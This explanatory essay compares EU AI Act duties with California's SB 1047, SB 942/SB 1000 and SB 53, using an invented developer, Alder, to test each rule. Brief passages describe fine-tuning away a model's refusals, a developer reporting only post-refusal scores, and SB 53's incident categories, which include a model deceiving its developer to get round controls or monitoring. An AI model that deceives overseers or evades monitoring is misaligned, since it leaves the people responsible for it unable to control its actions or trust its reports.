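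This is a better argument than the one about transparency, but it doesn't justify the whole exemption. Many of the smallest projects never needed the exemption, because their models fall below 10²³ FLOP. At Ai2's costs for Olmo 3 ($2.75 million for a model whose initial pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP), a model at that threshold would cost very roughly $250,000 to train, which a university or a start-up could afford but most hobbyists could not. The rules also rarely apply to people who fine-tune someone else's model. And the exemption has no limit on the developer's size, so a company worth hundreds of billions gets it for a small open model on the same terms as a university. The EU could have asked exempt developers to publish the results of any safety tests they had already run. This would take a small project perhaps an afternoon, and it would have required Alder to disclose its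 figures of 60 and four.

### The first requests for information

For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

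The Commission can also take a model off the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". This is a serious threat to a closed model, but recalling an open-weight model would not reach the copies that people had already downloaded. The power to evaluate models matters more here, because the Commission can use it before a model's release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

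The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers and was therefore well placed to know, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. It describes one set of requests about safety, covering security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and another about copyright and training data.

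Reports also differ on how many companies received them. Mondaq reports more than 30 in the copyright group alone. TVN24 quotes Virkkunen as saying that about ten companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright ones. Her figures fit the total of more than 30 in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), so Mondaq probably gave the total for both groups as the figure for the copyright group.

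The copyright requests went to companies that had not published detailed training summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. A year after the duty to publish these summaries took effect, some 20 companies had apparently not published the only document that the Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to make public. Some may have had only older models, for which they had another year to comply, and a request is not a finding that a company broke the law.

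The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies she did not name. She also said the Commission had sent companies instructions on how outside evaluations should work. In October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

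## California's SB 1047: open-source groups oppose a safety bill

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. The EU exempts many openly released models from some of its paperwork, but SB 1047 had no such exemption. A developer who published the weights of a very large model would have had nearly the same duties as one who kept them private, and open-source groups complained that open-source developers could not meet some of those duties.

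State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the bill. Its three sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI. Some of the bill's provisions required developers to disclose safety information, and others required them to prevent harm. Nearly all of the open-source groups' objections were to the second kind.

### Which models the bill covered

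The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million in computing. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model also counted as a developer, but only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change both FLOP thresholds with the approval of a nine-member board, which had one seat for the open-source community. The agency could not change the dollar thresholds, which rose only with inflation.

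The main threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Alder, the invented company, planned a 400-billion-weight successor to Heron. Training it would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter to two investment firms that opposed the bill, that nobody had publicly released a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The argument was so far about models that did not yet exist. Suppose Alder later trains one of these, Egret, with 1 trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens. The training takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and costs $150 million in computing.

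The bill addressed only "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is close to the idea of marginal risk. But harm from a model that pieced together obscure virology papers into a usable weapon would still count, even though the papers were public, as Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

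### Disclosure duties and control duties

| What the developer had to disclose | What the developer had to control |
|---|---|
| Publish its safety protocol, with redactions | Take reasonable care that the model and its derivatives do not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and publish the audit report, with redactions | Be able to shut down training and every copy under its control |
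| Report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours | Put appropriate safeguards in place before release |
| Send the attorney general a yearly statement on the model's risks and the developer's compliance | Not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains |

The bill's disclosure duties covered much of what safety advocates were asking for, including protection for employees who report dangers. Developers could redact trade secrets, confidential information and anything that would endanger the public, but the auditor would see the full documents and the attorney general could ask for them. Developers had to keep records of their tests detailed enough for others to repeat them, but surprisingly did not have to publish the results, so the public might never have learned how Egret did on Alder's virology questions. The bill did not require anyone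 to release weights, code or training data.

If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For Egret, the maximums would be $15 million and then $45 million. The attorney general could also ask a court for damages or an order to stop.

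### Shutting down a model that others have downloaded

The shutdown requirement caused the most alarm. An early version of the bill required developers to be able to halt a model and all its derivatives. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, responded to that version in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. It pointed out that developers have no control over a model once others have downloaded it, so no open-weight developer could comply.

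Wiener replied that he had never intended this. In May 2024, he wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024) that the duty applied to an open model only while it remained in the developer's possession. He called the provision friendlier to open-source developers than to closed ones. He then amended the bill to make the possession limit clearer, and by June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) was assuring the open-source community that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

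This answered the objection, but Alder could then switch off only its own copies of Egret. So the bill's protection against an open-weight model depended on what Alder did before releasing it.

Alder would also have had to consider what other people might do to Egret. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reports Wiener as saying that developers were not responsible if someone turned an open model into what was effectively a different one. The bill set that point very high. Fine-tuning Egret on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly two millionths of the amount that would make someone else the developer. Alder's safety protocol had to explain how its tests dealt with such changes. (Read literally, the final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out almost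 all of them. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the version that the committee analysed in June had no minimum.)

The AI Alliance had objected to an earlier form of this rule. A "limited duty exemption" would have freed developers from most duties unless outside experts could bring out a hazardous capability by fine-tuning the model. The group said that almost no model would qualify, because fine-tuning can add almost anything. That is true if an attacker has unlimited data and money, but a developer can estimate what a skilled attacker would achieve with realistic effort, as OpenAI did a year later with gpt-oss. Wiener removed the exemption in June. In August he clarified that developers were liable only if their model had materially contributed to the harm, so Alder would not be responsible for an attacker who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

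The AI Alliance also wanted developers' obligations to end once they no longer controlled a model. Wiener accepted this limit for the shutdown requirement but not for the duty of reasonable care. If that duty had ended at release, Alder could have avoided responsibility for a dangerous model by making it public.

Open-source developers reasonably replied that a company that might have to answer for what strangers do with its model can simply keep the weights private. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that opponents feared Meta would do this, leaving nothing for start-ups that couldn't afford to train their own models. After the August amendments, Brooks (2024) wrote in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that the bill might still suppress open releases by accident. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability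 AI, which publishes the weights of its image models.

### The letter of 8 August 2024

Three organisations wrote to Wiener while he was still amending the bill. They were Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models. The letter, which Mozilla (2024) published in full, supports the goal of responsible AI development but makes four complaints:

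- Vague definitions. Developers had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, which the bill explained only by saying that it did not mean full or practical certainty.
- Undue burdens on developers. They would have to certify outcomes that nobody could responsibly certify, and identify tests good enough to provide that assurance even for derivatives.
- Computing thresholds. From 2027 a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have wide freedom to decide which models the law covered. The three organisations expected start-ups and universities to pass the existing threshold before long.
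- The definition of open source. It left out models that developers publish with some legal or technical restrictions. The organisations suggested working with a body such as the Open Source Initiative on a broader one.

A week later, Wiener announced amendments that dealt with much of this. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, and certificates signed under penalty of perjury with statements of compliance. Developers had to record specific tests before release instead of before training. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division but gave its power over the thresholds to an existing agency. They also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which no agency could lower.

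The third complaint was weaker than it sounds, because a university would have had to spend more than $100 million on computing for one model before the bill applied, regardless of how much computation that bought. As for the fourth, the final text does not define open source. The Open Source Initiative would have been an odd choice of partner, because the definition it published that October excludes models whose licences restrict how people use them.

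To explain the second complaint, the organisations compared a model to a word processor, whose developer can't provide assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. This is a good argument against making developers guarantee what users will do, but it works less well against a duty of reasonable care, which doesn't require a guarantee. A kidnapper also gains almost nothing from a word processor, since he could write the note by hand, whereas the bill was aimed at models that might supply expertise an attacker lacked. The comparison does hold in that Alder would know no more about what people did with their copies of Egret than the maker of a word processor knows about what people write with it.

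The organisations praised one part of the bill, CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups that could not otherwise afford the computing power.

They also argued that open models protect safety and civil rights by "advancing transparency", since researchers, civil society and regulators can more easily test them and check that they comply with the law. Open weights do make it easier to test how a model behaves, but Egret's weights, like Heron's, would not show whether Alder had done the testing it promised in its protocol. An auditor might find that out. The organisations did not suggest that open weights could replace a protocol or an audit.

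### Whether they objected to disclosure

None of the four complaints is about publishing safety information. The second comes closest because it mentions tests and their results, but the objection is to proving that a model is safe, not to publishing the results.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the bill didn't yet require developers to publish their protocols and audit reports when the organisations wrote their letter. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows that the latest version was then that of 3 July, under which developers were to send these documents to the Frontier Model Division. Calvin's overview explains that Wiener added the duty to publish on 15 August, because the division that would have received the documents no longer existed. Still, the organisations knew that developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, undergo audits and hand over their protocols,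 and they didn't complain about those requirements either.

Mozilla's later statement is more useful because the bill included a duty to publish by the time the legislature passed it. Mozilla (2024) welcomed many of the changes and repeated its objection to the way the state would set computing thresholds, but said nothing against publishing protocols or audit reports. The statement is short and represents only one of the three organisations. It also mentions the thresholds as an example, so Mozilla may have had other objections. The AI Alliance asked for a workable exemption, duties limited to what developers control, and exceptions for open source. These requests fit the same pattern, though they too predate the duty to publish.

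So control was what these groups opposed. It doesn't follow that they would have campaigned for a bill that contained only the disclosure duties.

### Why safety advocates wanted more than disclosure

Supporters of the bill thought that companies under commercial pressure would not reliably act on what they knew. That June, current and former employees of AI companies had written that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and the Assembly committee quoted them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for "legislation with real teeth", and Wiener complained that the companies' voluntary commitments "are not enforceable", according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

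They were mainly arguing against relying on voluntary promises, but much of their argument also applies to a law that requires only disclosure. Suppose Egret gives useful answers to many of Alder's virology questions. Alder publishes the scores, its biologists' objections and an audit criticising its safeguards, then releases the weights on schedule. Alder has done everything a pure disclosure law requires. Public anger might persuade it to withdraw a closed model, but it can't withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Safety advocates therefore had most reason to insist on a duty of care for open-weight models, where open-source developers found it hardest to accept.

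Wiener stressed that under California's existing duty of care, anyone harmed by a model can sue its developer for failing to take reasonable care, whatever the model's size. Published test results would help that person show what the developer knew. But lawsuits normally come after the harm, and few companies could pay for a catastrophe.

SB 1047 would have let the attorney general act before a catastrophe occurred, since its final text allows penalties for an imminent threat. Wiener described this power inconsistently, which gave open-source developers some reason not to rely on his summaries. In his May letter, he wrote that the state could block a release that posed an imminent threat, but in his July letter, he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred.

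Much of the disagreement was about how dangerous large models would become. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reports that Dan Hendrycks, who headed the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, saw an 80% chance that powerful AI would pose an existential risk in the coming years. Anyone who believes that will want strict limits on releasing weights. The article argues that the bill looks like overkill to people who don't believe it, because the bill puts at risk models that start-ups and academics need. No test in 2024 could settle how dangerous future models would be, and Wiener agreed that existing models did not have the capabilities he was worried about. The disclosure duties were easier to defend because they would have produced evidence useful to both sides.

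### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted any law to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

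Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote, "Safety protocols must be adopted." He didn't mention open source or object to disclosure.

Wiener replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He had a point, and acting on the two criticisms would have affected open-source developers in opposite ways. A law that covered small models would have reached many of the projects that the $100 million threshold exempted. The AI Alliance had asked for AI to be regulated by how people use it, but that approach is difficult to apply to a developer who publishes weights and can't know what people will use them for.

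On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails" (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The resulting working group produced the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which the California Governor's Office (2025) released in June 2025. The report became the basis for Wiener's next bill, SB 53.

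## California's SB 942: labels on AI-generated content and irrevocable licences

Governor Newsom signed SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047. The act uses "transparency" in yet another sense, requiring companies to label images, video and audio made with their AI systems so that people can find out where the content came from. A company can comply without releasing weights or publishing safety tests.

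SB 942 is a consumer protection law, not a measure against catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of a bill to amend the act, lists the harms that legislators had in mind. They include fake nude pictures of schoolchildren, faked recordings of election candidates, and a fraud in Hong Kong in which a company lost $25.6 million after a video call with fake colleagues. The list does not include biological weapons or loss of control. SB 942's threshold was therefore based on a system's number of users, not the FLOP used in training, and the law could cover an image model far too small for SB 1047.

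### The labels and the detection tool

SB 942 took effect on 2 August 2026. It covered anyone who had produced a generative AI system that was open to the public in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. These providers had three main duties, as TechInformed explains:

- A hidden label. Every image, video or audio clip from the system must carry machine-readable information naming the provider, the system and its version, with the time of creation and a unique identifier. Where technically feasible, the label must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove".
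- A visible label. Users must have the option of adding a notice that people can see or hear.
- A free detection tool. Anyone can submit a file or a web address and learn whether that provider's system made or altered the content. The tool does not have to recognise other companies' systems, so someone with a suspicious picture may have to try several.

Providers can store a hidden label as metadata, information saved in the file alongside the picture, or as a watermark, a pattern in the picture itself that is too faint to notice. Metadata is easy to delete. The Assembly committee warns that screenshots, file compression and ordinary editing programs can also destroy watermarks. People can also make a real photograph look fake by passing it through an AI system that adds a watermark and changes nothing else.

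A provider that breaks the law owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately.

### A licence the developer can't revoke

SB 942 also requires a provider that licenses its system to others to make them agree by contract to keep the system's ability to add hidden labels. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. This is straightforward for a closed model, because the company can cut off the customer's access to its servers.

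Suppose Alder, the invented company, releases an image model named Lark, which soon has two million monthly users. Alder publishes the weights and code under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The code runs the model, then writes the hidden label into each picture. Dana, a programmer, deletes the labelling step and posts her version online. The licence allows this because it gives everyone a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to modify and redistribute the work.

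Alder finds out on Monday morning and has until Friday morning to revoke Dana's licence. But Dana has kept to all its conditions, so Alder has no grounds to revoke it. If Alder does nothing for 30 days after the deadline, it could owe $150,000.

SB 942 required Alder to make labelling a condition of the licence, and the Apache licence contains no such condition. On a literal reading, Alder broke the law as soon as it released a covered model under that licence, before Dana changed any code.

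Revoking Dana's licence would achieve little anyway, because the people who download her version have their own licences from Alder. They have not modified anything, so the duty to revoke does not apply to them. Similarly, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian (2026), argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that AI companies' power to cut off dangerous users comes from the contract for an online service, so it reaches only their own customers. SB 1047's shutdown requirement had the same problem.

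### SB 1000 and the coalition letter

State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 942, introduced SB 1000 in February 2026 to revise the act before it took effect. By June, the bill would have made these changes:

| | SB 942 | SB 1000, as amended on 9 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of systems with more than a million monthly users | Providers of systems of any size |
| Visible label | Users must have the option | No requirement |
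| Hidden label | Required | Required where technically feasible, but not for minor edits such as cropping |
| Tool for checking content | The provider's own | The provider's own or a compliant one from someone else |
| Licensee who removes the labelling | Provider revokes the licence within 96 hours of finding out | Provider terminates it within 72 hours, but only if it can identify the licensee |

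The June version also stated that providers did not have to monitor their licensees. According to the Assembly committee, the new wording was meant to make the clause compatible with common licensing practices. No organisation had registered opposition when the committee heard the bill on 16 June, although TechNet, a trade association, complained that model developers would still have to police other people's compliance.

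A week later, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned code-sharing site, announced that it had joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in a letter asking for amendments. The coalition said it supported the bill's aims. It objected that open-source licences are designed to be perpetual and irrevocable, so that people can build on shared code without fear of losing it, and that a duty to revoke them would create uncertainty for everyone who relies on that code, directly or indirectly.

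The coalition wanted California to follow the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content, which is separate from the code for general-purpose models described earlier. As GitHub describes it, an open-source developer satisfies the European code by explaining good practice to downstream users in the documentation. Alder would tell Dana how to keep the labels working and why she should, but would have no duty to punish her if she didn't. The California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) reports that the European experts who led the drafting of the marking rules say California's act helped them write those rules.

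The problem was older than GitHub's account suggests. SB 942 already contained a duty to revoke licences, and the June amendments had narrowed it to licensees the provider could identify.

The coalition's best argument is that California doesn't need the clause, because the act already applies directly to developers who modify and deploy a system. This became much more convincing once SB 1000 dropped SB 942's threshold of a million monthly users. If Dana runs her version of Lark as a public website, she is now probably a provider herself, with her own duty to label and her own liability for fines. The argument fails for someone who runs a copy that doesn't label its output at home and posts only the pictures, since his system isn't open to the public. The licence clause would cover him in theory, but Alder would rarely know who he was.

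### The Software Freedom Conservancy's reply

Some open-source advocates took the state's side. Bradley Kühn (2026) of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects and defends their licences, welcomes the labelling rules in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*. He accuses the coalition of misdescribing open-source licensing to avoid work that would benefit users. The charity also drafted a letter for supporters to send to Becker, saying that the bill has no fatal flaws regarding open source.

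Kühn first argues that the dispute is moot because widely used generative AI systems are not open source. They mostly run secret software on company servers, and GitHub did not name one model whose release the law would prevent. He is right that few systems would meet a strict definition of open source, but the licence clause applies whenever a provider licenses its system to someone else. An irrevocable licence on the weights therefore causes the conflict even if the training data stays secret. For example, Black Forest Labs released an image model, FLUX.1 [schnell], under the Apache licence in 2024.

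He then points out that permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, let people who redistribute software add their own terms. Alder could therefore release Lark under the MIT licence with an extra condition about labels. This would solve Alder's legal problem, and developers of open-weight models often write their own conditions, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3. But Lark would probably no longer be open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires that people be free to modify a system "for any purpose, including to change its output", which includes removing a label.

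Kühn's last argument concerns the General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share it on the same terms. Anyone who breaks the GPL's conditions automatically loses the rights it grants, so he considers terminating a licence compatible with open source. That is a fair correction to GitHub's claim about irrevocability, but it doesn't help Alder, because deleting a labelling step breaks none of the GPL's conditions.

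Where the GPL conflicts with another legal duty, Kühn relies on section 12 of the licence, under which anyone who cannot satisfy both "may not convey it at all", meaning that they must stop distributing the program. He presents this as evidence that the GPL already covered laws like California's. It did, but its solution is that nobody distributes the model, which is roughly what the coalition feared. If a court rejected his analysis, Kühn would add a suitable term to the GPL, which might work but would mean changing the licence to fit the statute.

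The coalition identified a real conflict, although it used the wrong word. An open-source licence can end when somebody breaks its conditions, but the standard licences don't require people to keep any particular feature, because the freedom to change software includes the freedom to remove features.

### What Newsom signed

Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately, so SB 942 had applied in its original form for only 59 days. The National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) confirms that the million-user threshold is gone, that the hidden label remains compulsory where technically feasible, and that providers can rely on someone else's checking tool. This last change matters a great deal to small developers, who now have the same duties as Google but could hardly afford to build and run their own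 tool.

The signed law also exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029. Disability Rights California had objected that some people with conditions such as ALS speak through AI-generated voices. Labelling that speech would mark their own words as synthetic and might reveal their disability.

It is less clear whether the coalition got the change it wanted. The National Law Review does not mention the licence clause. As late as August, WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, was proposing an addition to the terms that providers had to put in their licences. Under its proposal, a system that crops or resizes a labelled picture would write an updated label linked to the original.

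Another part of the act may matter more for open models. From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *AB 853* bars sites that host AI systems from knowingly offering one that fails to add the required labels. If somebody reports Dana's version to Hugging Face, the site will apparently have to remove it, whatever her licence allows. Hugging Face and GitHub therefore have a commercial interest in how the state treats modified models, as well as an interest in open-source principles.

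### Duties that follow knowledge and control

Derek Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that, as a general rule, a person's duties should reflect what they actually know and control. Lawmakers often assume that one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards, which is seldom true of open-source projects. Slater does not want to exempt these projects from regulation, but he thinks developers should not have a broad duty to monitor and control what others do with their work.

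The June version of SB 1000 went halfway towards this. Alder had to act only if it knew about the change and could identify who had made it. In that case, it still had to take back a right it no longer controlled.

Slater's first example is a Californian law requiring operating systems to collect users' ages and pass an age range to apps. Many versions of Linux, which volunteers often maintain, have no central user accounts, so their developers could not easily comply. Legislators then excluded anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Exempting open source in this way was probably sensible, but Slater says it is not the lesson he draws. A large company with plenty of control over its product could qualify by choosing such a licence.

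The serious objection to his rule is that nobody may then be responsible for harm. Suppose a fraudster uses Dana's version of Lark to fake photographs of an injured child and collects donations. Alder doesn't control Dana's copy, Dana doesn't know the fraudster, and the victims can't find him. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that developers of open-source generative AI should meet the same legal and ethical standards as everyone else, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research. On this view, Alder should not escape responsibility by releasing Lark in a form it can't control.

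Slater's rule leaves a smaller gap than this suggests if lawmakers apply it to the moment of release. Alder controlled how Lark added its labels, and could have trained the model to put a watermark into every picture. Such a watermark is harder to remove than a separate step in the code, though a skilled person might still manage it. A duty to take such precautions would fit the rule, and so does the duty on hosting sites, which can take down a model once they know about it. Neither duty would stop a fraudster who already has a copy on his own computer, but revoking his licence is unlikely to make him delete it either.

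## California's SB 53: what must be published, and by whom

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills. The new law keeps much of SB 1047's disclosure duties but drops its duties to control what a model might do. The largest developers must publish their plans for preventing a catastrophe and, with each new model, a summary of what their risk assessments found. These duties apply whether or not they release the weights, and the law doesn't require any developer to release weights, training data or code.

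LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the final Senate vote as 29 to 8. In his signing statement, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### From the California Report to the bill

SB 53 started as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and public computing. Senator Scott Wiener added the publishing and reporting duties on 8 July 2025, three weeks after the California Report came out. His announcement the next day, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes the duties as based on the report's recommendations and as a way to turn companies' voluntary promises into law.

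Bommasani and colleagues did not argue for or against any bill. They set out principles under the motto "trust but verify", meaning that companies should publish information about their systems and that independent people should be able to check it. SB 53 does more for the publishing than for the checking:

| What the California Report recommended | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| More public information on safety practices and testing before release | Requires frameworks and transparency reports |
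| More public information on how developers acquire data | Nothing |
| Evaluation by third parties, with legal protection for the evaluators | Requires large developers to describe how they use third parties, if they do |
| Whistleblower protection that might cover more than lawbreaking | Protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger |
| Incident reports, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | Sets up both |
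| Thresholds that the state can revise | Requires yearly recommendations to the legislature |

SB 53's gap on training data matters most to open-source advocates. California already had AB 2013, but outsiders can learn very little about a model's training data from the high-level summaries it requires.

### Which developers the law covers

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets two thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figure as in SB 1047. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

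The computing total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on its main training run and another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, it has trained a frontier model. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model apparently does not become a frontier developer unless their own computing exceeds the threshold, because the definition refers to computing power that "the person has used". Someone who uses 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to remove the refusals from Egret, the trillion-weight model that Alder trained in the earlier example, therefore has no duties under SB 53.

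The revenue test spares start-ups, but because it measures sales rather than investment, it also spares a company that has raised billions from investors and has few customers. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics, because small companies can build influential and risky models. They gave DeepSeek as an example.

In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, had passed the computing threshold (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). DeepSeek's latest models at the time were below the threshold, although CAISI had found them far easier to hijack or trick than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Scott Singer was a lead writer of the California Report.

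Outsiders have to rely on such estimates because SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their training compute. Even for an open-weight model, the public may therefore be unable to tell whether a developer has broken the law or was never covered by it. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The department must aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify, and it must consider the views of the open-source community, among others.

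### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Nearly everything in SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
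- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The provision on cyberattacks covers only those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a power grid would not count if a criminal directed the model through it step by step. A July 2025 draft had included models that only assist in a cyberattack.

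The definition also excludes the risk from information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This partly rejects the argument from marginal risk that supporters of open weights often make. Alder could rely on the exclusion if Egret's answers about viruses were in a textbook, but not if the only other source were an existing open-weight model. The legislature may have wanted to stop developers from excusing each risky model by citing the previous one, a concern Tse and colleagues raised about small increases in risk.

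### What large developers must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which is its written plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if so, and how it reviews the evidence before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover outside evaluators, industry standards, incident response, internal governance, and the security of "unreleased model weights". The developer must review the plan every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

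SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a developer's thresholds, tests or precautions. The developer chooses its own and then has to follow them. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, which is an improvement because companies have published safety reports late or not at all. But it also gives companies a reason to promise little and to keep those promises vague, since they are only bound by what they promise.

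Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third parties were involved, and what else they did to follow the framework. Developers can meet these requirements by including all this information in a system card.

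Suppose Alder's framework treats a model as dangerous if it gives useful answers to more than 20 of the company's 200 virology questions. Egret gives useful answers to 120 of them before Alder trains it to refuse, and to three afterwards. If Alder states in the framework that it tests the finished model, it can summarise the second test in its report and say that Egret is below the threshold, and it may not have to mention the 120 useful answers from the first test.

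For a closed model this might be adequate, since customers use only the finished version. If Alder publishes Egret's weights, the figure of 120 is much closer to what a skilled attacker would get. But SB 53 doesn't require Alder to test the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, unless Alder has committed to that test in its own framework.

SB 53 helps a little by barring frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. Alder knows how easily people can undo Egret's training, so it would be taking a legal risk if it announced that Egret could not help anyone make a virus.

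Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. For example, Alder could leave out its virology questions. It would have to explain what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it could without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for the unredacted documents. SB 53 has no such clause, though the attorney general could presumably demand them in a lawsuit.

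### What developers tell only the state

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury;
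- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, theft of weights and loss of control count as reportable incidents only if somebody dies or is injured. If a thief copied the weights of a company's best unreleased model and kept them, the company would not have to report the theft. In the EU, the theft of a systemic-risk model's weights can count as a serious incident in itself.

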